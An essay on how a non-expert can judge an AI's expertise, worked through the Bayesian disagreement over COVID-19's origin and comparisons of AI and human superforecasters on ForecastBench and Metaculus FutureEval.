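When two experts contradict each other, a novice who can't judge the question herself has to decide which of them is more credible. Goldman calls this the novice/expert problem and lists five kinds of evidence the novice might use: the experts' arguments, the agreement of other experts, assessments of the two by people qualified to judge (including credentials), signs of interest or bias, and track records. All five work differently when one of the experts is an AI.

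A novice often can't tell whether the claims in a technical argument are true, but she can watch how the experts respond to each other. Goldman takes it as some evidence of greater expertise when one expert answers every objection and the other does not. Quick, smooth answers are weaker evidence, because a well-coached witness can give them too. They are almost no evidence of an AI's expertise, because an AI can produce a fluent reply to any objection in seconds, whether or not a good reply exists. But an AI can break its case into hundreds of small claims, and the novice can check some of these, such as claims about what a document says.

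Agreement counts only if the people who agree would have been likely to notice a mistake. Goldman shows this with likelihood ratios. A likelihood ratio is how much more probable a piece of evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false. Suppose expert X accepts 80% of true claims and 20% of false ones, so that X's acceptance has a likelihood ratio of 4. If expert Y then agrees, the ratio for the two together is

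4 × (chance that Y agrees with X if the claim is true) / (chance that Y agrees with X if it is false).

Suppose expert X is four times as likely to believe a claim if it is true as if it is false. A novice who began at 50% should go to 80% after hearing that X believes it. If expert Y is as good as X and judges independently, hearing that Y also believes it should raise the novice to 94%, because the two ratios multiply to 16. If Y believes whatever X believes, Y's agreement adds no evidence and the novice should stay at 80%. The same holds if Y follows X only 40% of the time, as long as Y is no more likely to do so when X is right.

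A thousand runs of one AI model provide little more evidence than a few, because they tend to repeat the same mistakes. Models from different companies have learned from much of the same text, so they probably share some errors too. Agreement among humans is also weaker evidence if they have consulted the AI. If ten historians ask the same model before giving their opinions, their agreement may add little to the model's own answer.

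Credentials also rest on agreement, since examiners pass candidates who have mastered what the examiners believe. An AI's equivalent is its exam and benchmark results, which can show that it knows what evidence exists in a field and what leading researchers make of it. Goldman calls these the field's secondary questions, and he accepts that a person who knows only the answers to them is an expert in a weak sense. Expertise in the strong sense also requires true beliefs about the primary questions, such as what ended the Depression, and no examiner has the answers to those.

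An expert's interests can be easier for a novice to discover. Goldman cites a study of published reports on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of those with nonprofit funding reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies. Guerrero (2016), in *Living with Ignorance*, asks what to do when every expert may be biased, or when nobody knows which ones are. This is the usual situation with AI, because every leading model belongs to an organisation with interests. But people can test an AI for bias in ways that would never work on a person. They can ask it to judge the same evidence twice, with the names of two companies or countries swapped, and see whether its verdict changes, although this finds only the biases that somebody thinks to look for.

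Goldman concedes that a novice can seldom get the experts' track records. A juror, for instance, can't look up how often each expert witness has been right. An AI has a clear advantage here, since it can answer thousands of questions with known answers in an afternoon, and anyone can score the results. However, that record covers only one version of the model, and companies replace their models every few months. Goldman argues that proven experts who train others pass on some of their credibility. A new model could perhaps inherit trust from the old one in the same way, but testing the new model would be safer.

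### Disagreeing with a better judge

Philosophers have asked what people should do when they disagree with an epistemic peer, someone who has the same evidence and is equally good at judging it. In David Christensen's example, two friends divide a restaurant bill in their heads. One calculates that each share is $43, and the other gets $45. Philosophers with conciliatory views say both friends should become much less confident, because neither has any reason to think the other made the mistake. Those with steadfast views say the friend who reasoned correctly may stay confident, because the figures on the bill support that answer.

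An AI that judged better than people would not be their peer, so on a conciliatory view, people should move most of the way towards its answer when they disagree with it. Suppose a historian is right about 60% of yes-or-no claims of a certain kind and an AI is right about 90%, with independent errors. The probability that the AI is right and the historian wrong is 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36, and the probability of the reverse is 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.06. The AI is therefore right in 0.36 / 0.42, or about 86%, of their disagreements.

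A steadfast view lets the historian keep her opinion if she has weighed the evidence correctly and the AI has not. But she would feel just as sure if she had weighed it badly, and the AI's better record makes that the more likely explanation for their disagreement. Her case is stronger if she has evidence the AI never had, such as an archived letter that nobody has scanned, because they are then judging different evidence.

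The 86% also assumes that the AI's 90% accuracy holds for contested historical claims. If the 90% was measured on questions that were later settled, and the AI is right about only 70% of contested historical claims, it is right in only 61% of its disagreements with this historian.

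## What would a better-than-human verdict on the origin of COVID-19 require?

The dispute over the origin of COVID-19 is useful for examining judgment step by step, because several people who disagree about it have put their reasoning into numbers, so outsiders can see which steps they differ on.

### Market or laboratory

One hypothesis, which scientists call a zoonotic origin, is that the virus passed from bats to people through other wild animals, probably at the Huanan Seafood Market in Wuhan, China. The other is that it escaped from the Wuhan Institute of Virology, which studied bat coronaviruses, most likely because a worker caught it by accident.

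The main evidence that the pandemic began at the Wuhan market is where people first fell ill. Michigan Public's *Animal spillover?* (2026) describes two studies from 2022 in which the earliest known cases clustered around the market. In 2024 researchers added that the virus and wildlife able to carry it had been in the same small part of the market. Michael Worobey, an evolutionary biologist who worked on these studies, put the chance of such a cluster after a lab leak at 1 in 10,000. But nobody has found an infected animal from the market, and the data from the Chinese government were incomplete. *An Article in Science on Wet-Market Covid Origins is Unreliable* (Weissman, 2026) argues that the virus reached people earlier and somewhere else.

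Supporters of a lab leak point to the coincidence that the pandemic began in the same city as the Wuhan Institute of Virology, one of the world's biggest coronavirus laboratories, about a thousand miles from where the institute collected most of its bat viruses. They also point to the furin cleavage site, a short stretch of the virus that helps it infect human airways. No other known virus in its immediate family has one. In 2018 the institute and American colleagues proposed adding such sites to coronaviruses, but the funder rejected the proposal, which had assigned that work to the American side.

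Official bodies disagree too. In June 2025, 27 experts advising the World Health Organization called an animal origin the best supported hypothesis, but said they had not received much of the information they needed (WHO, 2025). Twenty-three of them repeated both points in *Nature* in 2026, in a comment excerpted in University of Nebraska Medical Center's *COVID's origins*. The American government instead favours a lab leak. The White House's *Lab Leak* (2025) presents a leak as the true origin, and ODNI, the office that oversees the US intelligence agencies, describes the institute's work as "widely viewed" as the source in *Press Releases 2026* (2026). The agencies remain divided, according to The Statesman's *Tulsi Gabbard releases declassified COVID-19 files alleging Fauci shaped virus-origin assessments*, and those that favour a leak do so with low to moderate confidence.

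### The $100,000 debate

Saar Wilf, an Israeli entrepreneur, has spent years developing Rootclaim, a method that splits the evidence on a disputed question into pieces and gives each a number. Rootclaim favoured a lab leak, and Wilf had a standing offer to bet $100,000 on any of its conclusions. Peter Miller, a programmer and physics student who had researched the origin of COVID-19 as a hobby, accepted the bet, although the stake was a large part of what he owned.

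The two sides agreed on two judges, Will van Treuren, who had a background in bacteriology and immunology, and Eric Stansifer, an applied mathematician with experience in mathematical virology. Each received $5,000 for about 100 hours of work. The debate took three video sessions, on the early cases, the virus's genetics and how to combine the evidence. In each session, both sides argued for an hour and a half and then answered questions. Yuri Deigin, a biotechnology entrepreneur, replaced Wilf in the genetics session.

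Both judges decided for Miller, in separate written verdicts released in February 2024. The blogger Scott Alexander, who recounts the debate in Astral Codex Ten's *Practically-A-Book Review*, began near 50-50 and ended 90% sure of an animal origin. He is not a neutral source, since he earned $1,000 for holding the stakes and later bet heavily on the same side as Miller.

Wilf did not change his mind, and by the end of the debate Rootclaim had raised its probability of a lab leak. He said that Miller probably knew more about the subject than anyone in the world, but that the judges had combined the evidence wrongly. In *Rootclaim's COVID-19 Origins debate results* (Wilf, 2024), he complains that he deliberately kept his numbers moderate while Miller offered extreme ones, and that when the judges couldn't decide between the two, they ended up with something like an average, which favoured Miller.

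The two debaters, the two judges and two viewers, Alexander and Daniel Filan, each produced a calculation. Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Comments On The Lab Leak Debate* gives the results as powers of ten, which work out as follows.

| Person | Odds | Probability of a lab leak |
|---|---|---|
| Wilf | 500 to 1 for a lab leak | 99.8% |
| Alexander | 16 to 1 for an animal origin | 6% |
| Filan | 25 to 1 for an animal origin | 4% |
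| van Treuren | 320 to 1 for an animal origin | 0.3% |
| Stansifer | 1,300 to 1 for an animal origin | 0.08% |
| Miller | 500 billion billion to 1 for an animal origin | practically zero |

The estimates span 23 orders of magnitude, partly because Miller gave an extreme figure as a joke. Miller was answering Wilf, who had mentioned odds of 700 million to one for a leak to show where the evidence would lead if nobody allowed for human error. Without Miller's figure, the highest and lowest odds still differ by a factor of about 600,000. Even among the four people who had not argued a side, the odds differ by a factor of about 80, which is the gap between being 90% sure of one hypothesis and 90% sure of the other.

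They had all seen the same debate. To reach a verdict, each had to find the relevant evidence, estimate how well each hypothesis explained it, work out which pieces of evidence depended on one another, decide which sources to distrust and judge how uncertain to remain. Multiplying the resulting numbers together is easy, so an AI that judged the question better than these people would have to be better at at least one of these tasks.

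### Multiplying odds

The calculations all rest on Bayesian updating, a rule for changing a probability in response to evidence. It is simplest with odds. A probability of 75% is the same as odds of 3 to 1, and the rule is

odds after the evidence = odds before × likelihood ratio of each item in turn.

The odds of a claim before seeing the evidence are called the prior. Suppose the prior is 1 to 100, or about 1%, and there are ten items of evidence, each three times as probable if the claim is true as if it is false. If the items are independent, the ratios multiply to 3^10, or 59,049. The odds become about 590 to 1, so the claim is 99.8% likely.

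Now suppose the ten items are newspaper reports that all repeat one anonymous official. After the first report, the other nine would appear whether or not the official was right, so each has a likelihood ratio of 1. The combined ratio stays at 3, and the claim is about 3% likely. Real evidence often falls between these two cases. If each later item has a ratio of 1.2 rather than 3, the combined ratio for all ten is about 15.

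The likelihood ratio for each piece of evidence has to take into account the evidence already counted, just as a second expert's opinion should be given less weight if they may have copied the first. Judges usually have to estimate the size of this adjustment, and their errors add up quickly over a long list.

### How surprising was the market?

Much of the disagreement between Wilf and his critics is over one likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable an early cluster at the Huanan market would be if the virus came from an animal than if it came from the laboratory.

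Miller reasoned that a leaked virus could have surfaced anywhere in Wuhan, and that about one resident in 10,000 worked at the market. He treated a market outbreak as close to certain under an animal origin, which gives a ratio of 10,000 in favor of that origin. Alexander also started at 10,000 but reduced it to 500. He divided by four because the market offered perhaps a quarter of the city's opportunities for an animal virus to reach people, and by another five because Wilf disagreed so strongly.

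Wilf argued that both halves of the ratio were wrong. Animal viruses can also reach people in places such as restaurants, so he put the chance of an outbreak at the market below 3% if the virus came from an animal. He put the chance at 1% or more if it came from a lab, because any virus is likely to spread in a big, crowded, badly ventilated market with cold wet surfaces, and because COVID-19 outbreaks later began at other seafood markets in places that had been free of it. The ratio is then at most 3. Miller and Alexander answer that infected seafood or workers started those later outbreaks, so the outbreaks show what happens when a market's supplies or staff bring the virus in. They also point out that cases at Huanan doubled about every three and a half days, the normal rate, so the market did not make the virus spread unusually fast.

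A simplified calculation shows how much depends on this. Take invented prior odds of 10 to 1 for an animal origin. Suppose a natural pandemic had a 3% chance of starting in Wuhan, as Miller estimated, while a leak from the institute was bound to start there. Let the furin cleavage site favour a leak by 20 to 1, the figure Wilf used. The odds for an animal origin are then 10 × 0.03 × 1/20 = 0.015, before counting the market. Multiplying by the three ratios gives:

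- with Miller's 10,000, odds of 150 to 1, so an animal origin is 99% likely;
- with Alexander's 500, odds of 7.5 to 1, or 88%;
- with Wilf's 3, odds of 0.045 to 1, or 4%.

People who agreed on every other number could therefore reach opposite conclusions. Wilf makes the same point about Alexander's actual calculation, which he says would shift to 94% for a lab leak if it gave the market cluster no weight.

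The priors caused some disagreement too. Wilf put the chance that a natural pandemic would start in Wuhan at 1.5%, while Miller went as high as 10% because the city is a centre of the wildlife trade. This roughly sevenfold difference matters, but far less than the gap over the market. Arithmetic caused little of the disagreement, although Alexander's first version mistakenly gave 99.999% for an animal origin. He planned to ignore that result and go on believing 90%. The corrected version gave 95%. A spreadsheet or an AI can catch such a mistake, and anyone who understood the rule would soon accept the correction.

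Wilf's best argument is that a figure like 1 in 10,000 is only as good as the model behind it. A DNA match may have a one-in-a-billion chance of occurring at random, but laboratories mix up samples much more often than that. Suppose Miller's 1 in 10,000 is right if his picture of the outbreak is right, but there is a 2% chance that the picture is badly wrong, in which case a leak would surface at the market one time in five. The overall chance is

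0.98 × 0.0001 + 0.02 × 0.2 ≈ 0.0041,

or about 1 in 240. Nearly all of it comes from the possibility of error. Alexander accepts the point but warns against overdoing it. Someone who thinks of 100 things that could stop the sun from rising, and insists on being only 99% sure about each, will give tomorrow's sunrise a 37% chance.

There is also a way to notice that something has gone wrong. Some people following the debate found the market almost impossible to explain by a leak and the furin cleavage site almost impossible to explain by nature. Wilf pointed out that this should hardly ever happen. If a hypothesis is true, the chance of meeting evidence that favours its rival by 10,000 to 1 or more is at most 1 in 10,000, because such evidence is by definition at least that much rarer under the truth. A judge who finds huge ratios on both sides has probably misjudged at least one of them. (Smaller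 coincidences are to be expected. Anyone who examines fifty features of a virus should find about one that had only a one-in-fifty chance.)

An AI could get better at these estimates by practising on questions with known answers, such as how often outbreaks of known origin begin in markets. But only a few pandemics resemble COVID-19, so much of each estimate would still rest on judgment.

### Counting evidence once

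Miller reached his extreme total by multiplying about twenty factors, and Alexander uses it to show how this method can overlook dependence between factors. The virus has an unusual version of the furin cleavage site that laboratories don't normally use. Perhaps there is a 1 in 10 chance that engineers would choose the main part of it and a 1 in 20 chance that they would add the odd extra piece in front. Multiplying these gives 1 in 200. But engineers who made the first choice may have been testing unusual sites, in which case the second would not be very surprising. If the first choice raises the chance of the second to 1 in 2, the total is 1 in 20.

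The prior raises a similar problem. A judge might count the general risk of a laboratory accident, the fact that the pandemic began in Wuhan and the chance that a virus would escape from that particular institute. Miller and Alexander argued over whether using all three was double-counting.

Opinions about the dispute also influence each other. Around the time of the verdict, Good Judgment, a company that employs superforecasters, reported that its panel gave 74% to an animal origin, 25% to a lab leak and 1% to something else. This may not be independent support for the judges, because the panel named the debate among its ten most interesting sources. Scene Wiki's *Superforecasters* records that Alexander suspected the verdict had caused a late rise in the panel's estimate. The client also influenced the panel by sending it questions and articles in December, after which the figure for an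 animal origin fell from 73% to 67% before recovering.

The scientific papers overlap too, since Worobey worked on several of the most important ones, and they draw on much of the same Chinese data. On the other side, the White House and the intelligence director's office belonged to one administration. A judge would have to trace each claim back to the samples, records or witnesses it came from and count those. This tedious work suits an AI, which can read every paper and follow every citation. Agreement among several AI models that had read the same papers would also have to count for less, because their judgments wouldn't be independent.

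### Missing evidence and motivated sources

Some of the best evidence in this dispute came from unexpected places. The Chinese authorities denied that the market had a stall selling raccoon dogs, which can carry such viruses. But a virologist visiting Wuhan in 2014 had photographed the stall, thinking it looked like a place where a pandemic might start. After the debate, a freedom of information request produced early drafts of the 2018 proposal. In one draft, the American researchers assured their Chinese colleagues that the Chinese team could do some of the laboratory tests, which weakened Miller's argument about who would have done the work. Miller replied that those tests were not the kind needed to make the virus.

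An AI could search for facts like these much faster than people can, and it could also check accounts for consistency. Wilf cited a British man in Wuhan who said he had fallen ill in November 2019, before the first confirmed case. The man said in one interview that he had spent two weeks in hospital, and in another that he was home within a day or so. Spotting that contradiction takes no special knowledge of viruses.

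Almost every source on the origin of COVID-19 has some motive to mislead. China's government did not want blame for the pandemic. Virologists had their laboratories and funding to protect. According to Astral Codex Ten, leaked messages show that some of them privately put the odds of a lab leak near 50-50 early on but wanted to play the idea down in public. American politicians gain from blaming China or their opponents.

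Chinese officials' secrecy favours a lab leak only to the extent that they would have been more secretive about a leak than about a market outbreak. If they would have hidden data 90% of the time after a leak and 80% of the time after a market outbreak, the likelihood ratio in favour of a leak is only about 1.1. The superforecasters mostly agreed about how often animal viruses reach people. They disagreed most over whether Chinese officials had behaved like people hiding a laboratory accident or as an authoritarian government would in any crisis. Someone who understood Chinese officials better might improve on the superforecasters' verdict without knowing any more virology.

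A judge also has to separate the strength of a case from the skill of the person presenting it. Miller seemed to remember every detail of every study and had slides ready for almost any challenge. Wilf thought this might have swayed the judges more than the evidence did, and wanted any future debate to be in writing. People judging an AI's case would face the same difficulty in a worse form. (Researchers have tried debates between AIs on other claims about COVID-19.)

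Alexander suggested a test of Rootclaim's method that would also suit an AI. Wilf could train five people in the method and see whether they independently reached similar answers. If they disagreed wildly, the method would not be reliable. Agreement would be encouraging but weaker evidence, because all five could have learned the same mistake.

### The most that the evidence can support

An AI that did all of this perfectly might still be unsure of the answer. Imagine every outbreak that could have left exactly the evidence people now have. If 70% of them began with an animal, the right verdict is a 70% probability of an animal origin. More intelligence can't raise that number, because nothing in the evidence distinguishes those outbreaks from the other 30%.

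Claiming more certainty than the evidence supports makes the expected Brier score worse. Across many questions where the favored answer is right 70% of the time, a judge who says 95% averages 0.27, compared with 0.21 for one who says 70% (lower is better). An AI that sounded surer than human experts could therefore be a worse judge. A superhuman verdict might look disappointing, since it could be close to the superforecasters' 2024 forecast and differ mainly in having better reasons.

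The real limit may not be 70%. People may have missed something in the existing data, and a better analyst who found it could move the figure a long way. But some of the evidence is probably gone. China had the animals at the market killed without testing any raccoon dogs for the virus. Antibodies in the traders who handled the animals might once have shown who caught it first, but most traders have probably since caught COVID-19 from other people.

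Other evidence exists but is not public. The World Health Organization's experts are still waiting for information they requested. In the United States, large parts of the intelligence records released in June 2026 remain blacked out, according to *Newly released U.S. intelligence memo reveals plans for independent COVID origins study*, by U.S. Right to Know, a campaign group that sued for the records. The intelligence director's office says it can't release more. *Former CIA officer challenges secrecy over COVID origins records* (Kamb, 2026) reports that a retired CIA officer disputes this, saying the reports were still readable with the secret parts removed.

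New evidence could settle the question even if more analysis of the existing evidence can't. Suppose the best estimate is a 70% chance of an animal origin and a 30% chance of a lab leak, and the Wuhan Institute of Virology opens all its records. Say the records would have a 60% chance of revealing a close ancestor of the virus if it leaked from the lab, and no chance if it had an animal origin. There would then be an 18% chance (0.3 × 0.6) that the records confirm a leak. If they reveal no such ancestor, the probability of an animal origin rises to 0.70 / 0.82, or about 85%. An AI could work out which documents or samples would change the estimate most, but the people who hold them would still have to release them.

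### A bet about changing minds

The origin of COVID-19 may never be known, so bets on it have to be decided by something other than the answer itself. In 2024 Alexander bet one or more anonymous lab-leak supporters that new evidence over the next two years would not lead superforecasters, who then leaned towards an animal origin, to favour a leak. In August 2026 he announced in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 446* that the latest poll was about the same as before. He won $250,000, and Miller, who had joined the bet, won a similar amount.

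Alexander said his bet was "only partly on the merits" of the argument about COVID-19. He was betting at least as much on two things that could be true however the pandemic began: that decisive evidence about a controversial event rarely appears four to six years afterwards, and that people rarely change their minds without it.

The result is therefore very weak evidence about the virus's origin, because Alexander would probably have won the bet even if there had been a leak that stayed hidden. Suppose the superforecasters had a 98% chance of standing by an animal origin if it was true, and a 90% chance if there had been a hidden leak. The likelihood ratio is 98/90, or about 1.09, which would raise someone's confidence in an animal origin from 75% to less than 77%. The poll does count against anyone who had predicted that two more years of documents and papers would turn careful readers towards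 a leak.

Wilf had seen this problem in an earlier negotiation with Alexander, over whether vitamin D treats COVID-19. He first offered to bet that scientists would soon acknowledge that it worked better than two standard drugs, then withdrew those terms. According to Scene Wiki's *Rootclaim*, he still believed in vitamin D but had come to doubt that scientists would change their minds quickly enough for him to win the bet.

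## Have AI forecasters caught up with the best human forecasters?

By late 2026, the best AI forecasters were about as accurate as the best human ones on questions that resolve within months, with neither clearly ahead.

Forecasting is the scorable task most similar to judging contested claims. Estimating whether a ceasefire will hold, like judging the origin of COVID-19, requires weighing incomplete evidence from sources with motives to mislead, and informed people disagree about both. But a forecasting question has a resolution, an event or ruling that settles it as true or false. The answer also can't leak to the AI in advance, because it doesn't exist yet.

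### How ForecastBench compares people and AI

ForecastBench, which the Forecasting Research Institute runs, is the main test that compares AI systems with superforecasters. Every two weeks the institute sets 500 yes-or-no questions, as Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger explain in *How well can large language models predict the future?* Half are dataset questions, which a program generates from regularly updated figures. One asked whether the Philippines would have more riots than usual over a 30-day period. The other half are market questions, which come from prediction markets and forecasting websites. One asked whether fighting between India and Pakistan would cause at least 100 military casualties by a certain date. The two halves count equally in the overall score.

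The superforecasters answered their questions in July 2024, and today's AI systems answer different ones, so the institute has to adjust for difficulty. On a market question, it subtracts the market price's squared error from the forecaster's. Suppose the market price implies a 60% chance of an event, a forecaster predicts 70%, and the event happens. The forecaster's adjusted score is 0.09 − 0.16 = −0.07, and a negative score means beating the market. If the market probability had been 95% and the forecast 90%, the score would be 0.01 − 0.0025 = 0.0075. This score is worse, even though the forecast was closer to the truth, because the question was easier and the market's forecast was closer still.

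Because dataset questions have no market price, the institute fits a statistical model that uses everyone's results to estimate each question's difficulty and each forecaster's skill. A new AI system and the superforecasters may have no questions in common, in which case the model compares them indirectly, through the results of older systems.

The published scores use the Brier Index, which Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds introduce in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*. The index is (1 − √Brier score) × 100, so always answering 50% scores 50 and perfect forecasts score 100.

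In October 2025, superforecasters had a difficulty-adjusted Brier score of 0.081 (lower is better) and the best AI had 0.101. The Forecasting Research Institute projected that AI would catch up around November 2026. By the following spring, the gap had narrowed only slightly, from 0.020 to 0.017, and the projection had slipped to 2027. In July 2026, the institute published *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. The top system, from Cassi AI, had a p-value of 0.41, meaning that if it and the superforecasters were equally accurate, chance would produce a gap at least this large in the same direction 41% of the time. Two systems from xAI had p-values of 0.16 and 0.15, and one from Google DeepMind had 0.14.

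A high p-value does not show that two forecasters are equally good, because a test too small to detect a difference will usually give one too. But later scores were just as close. By the autumn, according to Harford, superforecasters scored 68.9 on the Brier Index, the best AI systems scored 68.8, and ordinary people scored 62.8.

Cassi's system breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent information, filters what it finds and combines forecasts from several models. Robert de Neufville, who works with Preseen, a rival AI forecasting company, wrote in 2025 that language models could not compete with the best people on political questions. He retracts that claim in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026). He now thinks human forecasters often rely on judgment because proper analysis would take too long, whereas an AI can do a week of his research in half an hour. For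 one question, Preseen's system read Ethiopian election results in Amharic.

### The same questions at the same time

Metaculus, a forecasting website, runs a more direct comparison called FutureEval. It matches AI forecasters (bots) against ten professional forecasters chosen for their records on the site. Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results* reports that both sides answered the same 99 questions in early 2026. The professionals had three days for each question and could discuss it with one another. The bots answered in the last hour and a half, without seeing the professionals' forecasts. Metaculus picked the best ten bots by their results on the other questions in their tournament, so that luck on the shared questions could not affect which bots it chose. It then combined each side's forecasts, mostly by taking the median.

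For a yes-or-no question, the bots' score is

100 × ln(probability the bots gave to what happened / probability the professionals gave to it).

If the professionals gave the actual outcome a 66% chance and the bots gave it 60%, the bots score about −9.5. A score of zero means the two sides did equally well.

| Season | Bots' average score | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Summer 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
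| Autumn 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1 |
| Early 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Spring 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
| Early 2026 | −1.25 | −4.9 to 2.4 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | roughly −7 to 6 |

The last row comes from *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), and its interval is calculated from the reported p-value of 0.935. The professionals' lead of 0.26 points means they typically gave the actual outcome a probability only about 0.3% higher than the bots did, for example 60.2% instead of 60%. In spring 2025, their probabilities were typically about 22% higher. The bots clearly improved between 2025 and 2026, since the intervals for those years do not overlap, but the change between the two seasons of 2026 could easily be chance (p = 0.784).

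The best individual forecasters are still human. In the summer season, four of the ten professionals beat every bot, and professionals took six of the top ten places, down from nine in the previous season. A larger team of bots can also do worse than a smaller one. The best ten bots together nearly matched the professionals, but a team of all 274 scored −12.08, probably because the weak bots pulled the median forecast away from those of the good ones.

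Metaculus also holds an open contest each season, the Metaculus Cup, with about fifty questions, so few that a good forecaster can finish almost anywhere. In spring 2026, people took the first two places and a bot from Preseen came third, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*. Partway through the summer Cup, the same bot was around 40th. By August 20 a different bot led, and bots held five of the top ten places.

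In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) concluded in November that specialised AI forecasters "now equal or beat top human performance" on traditional questions, with general models such as ChatGPT and Claude about six months behind. Wilson's figures, published twelve days later, support the claim that specialised forecasters equal top humans, but not that they beat them.

### How many questions a comparison needs

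A test has to be much larger than most of these to separate two good forecasters. Suppose both answer the same questions and one is truly better by 0.01 in Brier score. On any single question luck matters far more than that, so let the difference between their scores vary with a standard deviation of 0.1. The usual formula for the number of questions is

n = ((1.96 + 0.84) × standard deviation / gap)².

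The 1.96 sets the usual significance threshold, a 5% risk of finding a difference when there is none. The 0.84 gives the test 80% power, an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real. With these figures, n = (2.8 × 0.1 / 0.01)² = 28², or about 780 questions.

Halving the gap between two forecasters quadruples the number of questions needed to confirm it. In August 2026, Cassi's system had a measured lead of about 0.005 over the superforecasters on ForecastBench's market questions. Confirming a true gap of that size would take more than 3,000 questions under the same assumptions, but only 57 of the superforecasters' market questions had resolved. Even more are needed if each side answers different questions, because an unusually easy or hard set no longer affects both equally.

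FutureEval's tests are also small. Judging by how much the scores varied, the early 2026 test could reliably detect a true gap of about five points, and the summer test a gap of about nine. Both tests were large enough to rule out a deficit like that of spring 2025, but either side could still be several points better than the other.

The calculation also assumes that questions are independent, but they often aren't. Good Judgment's *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (2026) compares superforecasters with a prediction market on 16 American elections. The superforecasters scored 0.086 and the market 0.101 (lower is better), with one race still uncalled. Iowa, Ohio and Michigan account for about three quarters of this lead. In all three, the superforecasters gave the Democrat a better chance than the market did, and the Democrat won. A single correct guess that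 the polls were underrating Democrats could therefore have produced most of the lead.

### A human score from 2024

Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' forecasts to governments and companies, disputes that AI has caught up with the best human forecasters. Its article *Not So Fast* objects that ForecastBench keeps adding improved AI systems but last collected human forecasts in July 2024. The human forecasters worked largely alone and seldom updated their answers, although research on superforecasting found that teams do better than individuals. An earlier article, *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)*, says the forecasters had many questions to answer in little time. About eight people answered each question, whereas the company normally assigns at least 16. AI developers have had two years to study what kinds of dataset questions come up.

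The company has a commercial interest in this, but the Forecasting Research Institute accepts the main point. It warned in July that its comparison "relies on a statistical extrapolation that grows less reliable over time". Comparing published scores across dates can also mislead. In April 2026, Good Judgment cited the superforecasters' lead on market questions, 80.3 to 75.8 on the Brier Index. By August the superforecasters' score had dropped to 75.6, although none of their forecasts had changed, because the index includes the average difficulty of all the market questions so far and the newer ones had been harder.

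Much of this objection doesn't apply to FutureEval, where the professionals forecast the same questions at the same time as the bots and could talk to one another. The professionals led by wide margins until 2025, as Good Judgment pointed out in July, but had lost most of that lead in 2026. In *The Hype and the Evidence about AI Forecasting*, Hatch replies for Good Judgment that Metaculus professionals are not superforecasters, who qualify by a different route and work in trained teams. A full superforecaster team might still beat the bots. Hatch has invited the leading AI companies to a contest on equal terms, and wrote in the summer that none had answered.

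The Forecasting Research Institute planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026, and Harford reported in October that it was still gathering human forecasts. New human forecasts would remove the two-year gap. Good Judgment thinks the gap would start growing again unless people take part continuously, since the AI systems would keep improving after the round ended.

### Leaning on the market

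For each market question, ForecastBench gives forecasters the market's price from ten days before the forecasts are due. An AI can do quite well by copying that price. GPT-4.5, an OpenAI model, led on the market questions in 2025. Its forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it was given, and on 26 of 122 questions it submitted the exact price.

A score therefore has to be compared with the score a forecaster would get by copying the market price. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) made this comparison for 527 entries and found that 442 were significantly worse than the market. After correcting for the number of tests, none was demonstrably better. Two entries seemed to beat the market before the correction, but about two of the other 85 would be expected to do so by luck even if none had a real advantage.

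Dominus describes the market price in this comparison as the one the forecasters were given, but the calculation uses the price on the day the forecasts were due. That price was ten days newer and somewhat more accurate, with a Brier score of 0.077 compared with 0.084, so some of the 442 may have improved on the price they saw. By a rougher count using the older price, 204 of the 273 entries on the public leaderboard did no better than a forecaster who copied it.

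The two entries that seemed to beat the market were Cassi's system (p = 0.004) and the superforecasters (p = 0.017). Dominus argues that both results deserve attention even without the correction, because other people had singled out both entries before the analysis. This is a fair defence of the superforecasters' result but a weaker one of Cassi's, because the Forecasting Research Institute had singled out Cassi's system for scoring well on many of the same questions.

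The superforecasters also saw the market prices, and at least one wrote that the market's 36% seemed about right, so the prices did not give AI an unfair advantage. But parity on these questions means that the best AI and the best people add about equally little to a price that already combines many people's views. Without the price or any search tools, the institute's own test models scored 51.5 on market questions, barely above the 50 for always answering 50%. With the price, they scored 68.1, below the 70.9 they would have earned by copying it.

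Good Judgment also cites a *Financial Times* test on the Federal Reserve's interest rate decisions. An AI forecaster did as well as the market, but according to its explanation of one forecast, it had "relied heavily on market-based trackers". Good Judgment says that superforecasters have consistently beaten the market on these decisions. However, the Federal Reserve makes only about eight a year, so it would take a long time to show a consistent advantage convincingly.

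This objection matters more for contested claims than for forecasting. Someone who wants to know next month's interest rate doesn't care whether the AI got its answer from a market. But an AI judging a dispute about the causes of the Great Depression has no market price to start from, and if it starts from the majority view of historians instead, it will inherit whatever mistakes they share.

### How much room is there above people?

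In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams with simple automated tools, at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections. They argue that AI quickly surpassed people at chess after matching them because people calculate slowly, but that speed matters little in most tasks. Many tasks also have a high "irreducible error", which comes from chance in the world, and they think trained people are already close to that limit.

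The expected Brier score is p(1 − p) + (f − p)², where f is the forecast. If p is the best probability that the evidence allows, the first term is irreducible error, and a better forecaster can only reduce the second by bringing f closer to p. The superforecasters' raw score on the resolved market questions was 0.083. If 0.075 of that was irreducible, a perfect forecaster would beat them by only 0.008, and confirming the difference would take about 1,200 questions under the earlier assumptions. If only 0.04 was irreducible, the lead would be 0.043, and confirming it would take about 40 questions.

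Nobody knows which is closer to the truth, because nobody can observe p. A forecaster who scores lower over many questions proves that there was room for improvement, but forecasters may fail to improve even when there is room. The best AI and the superforecasters have similar scores, which is what one would expect if both were near the limit, but also if AI were passing the human level as it continued to improve.

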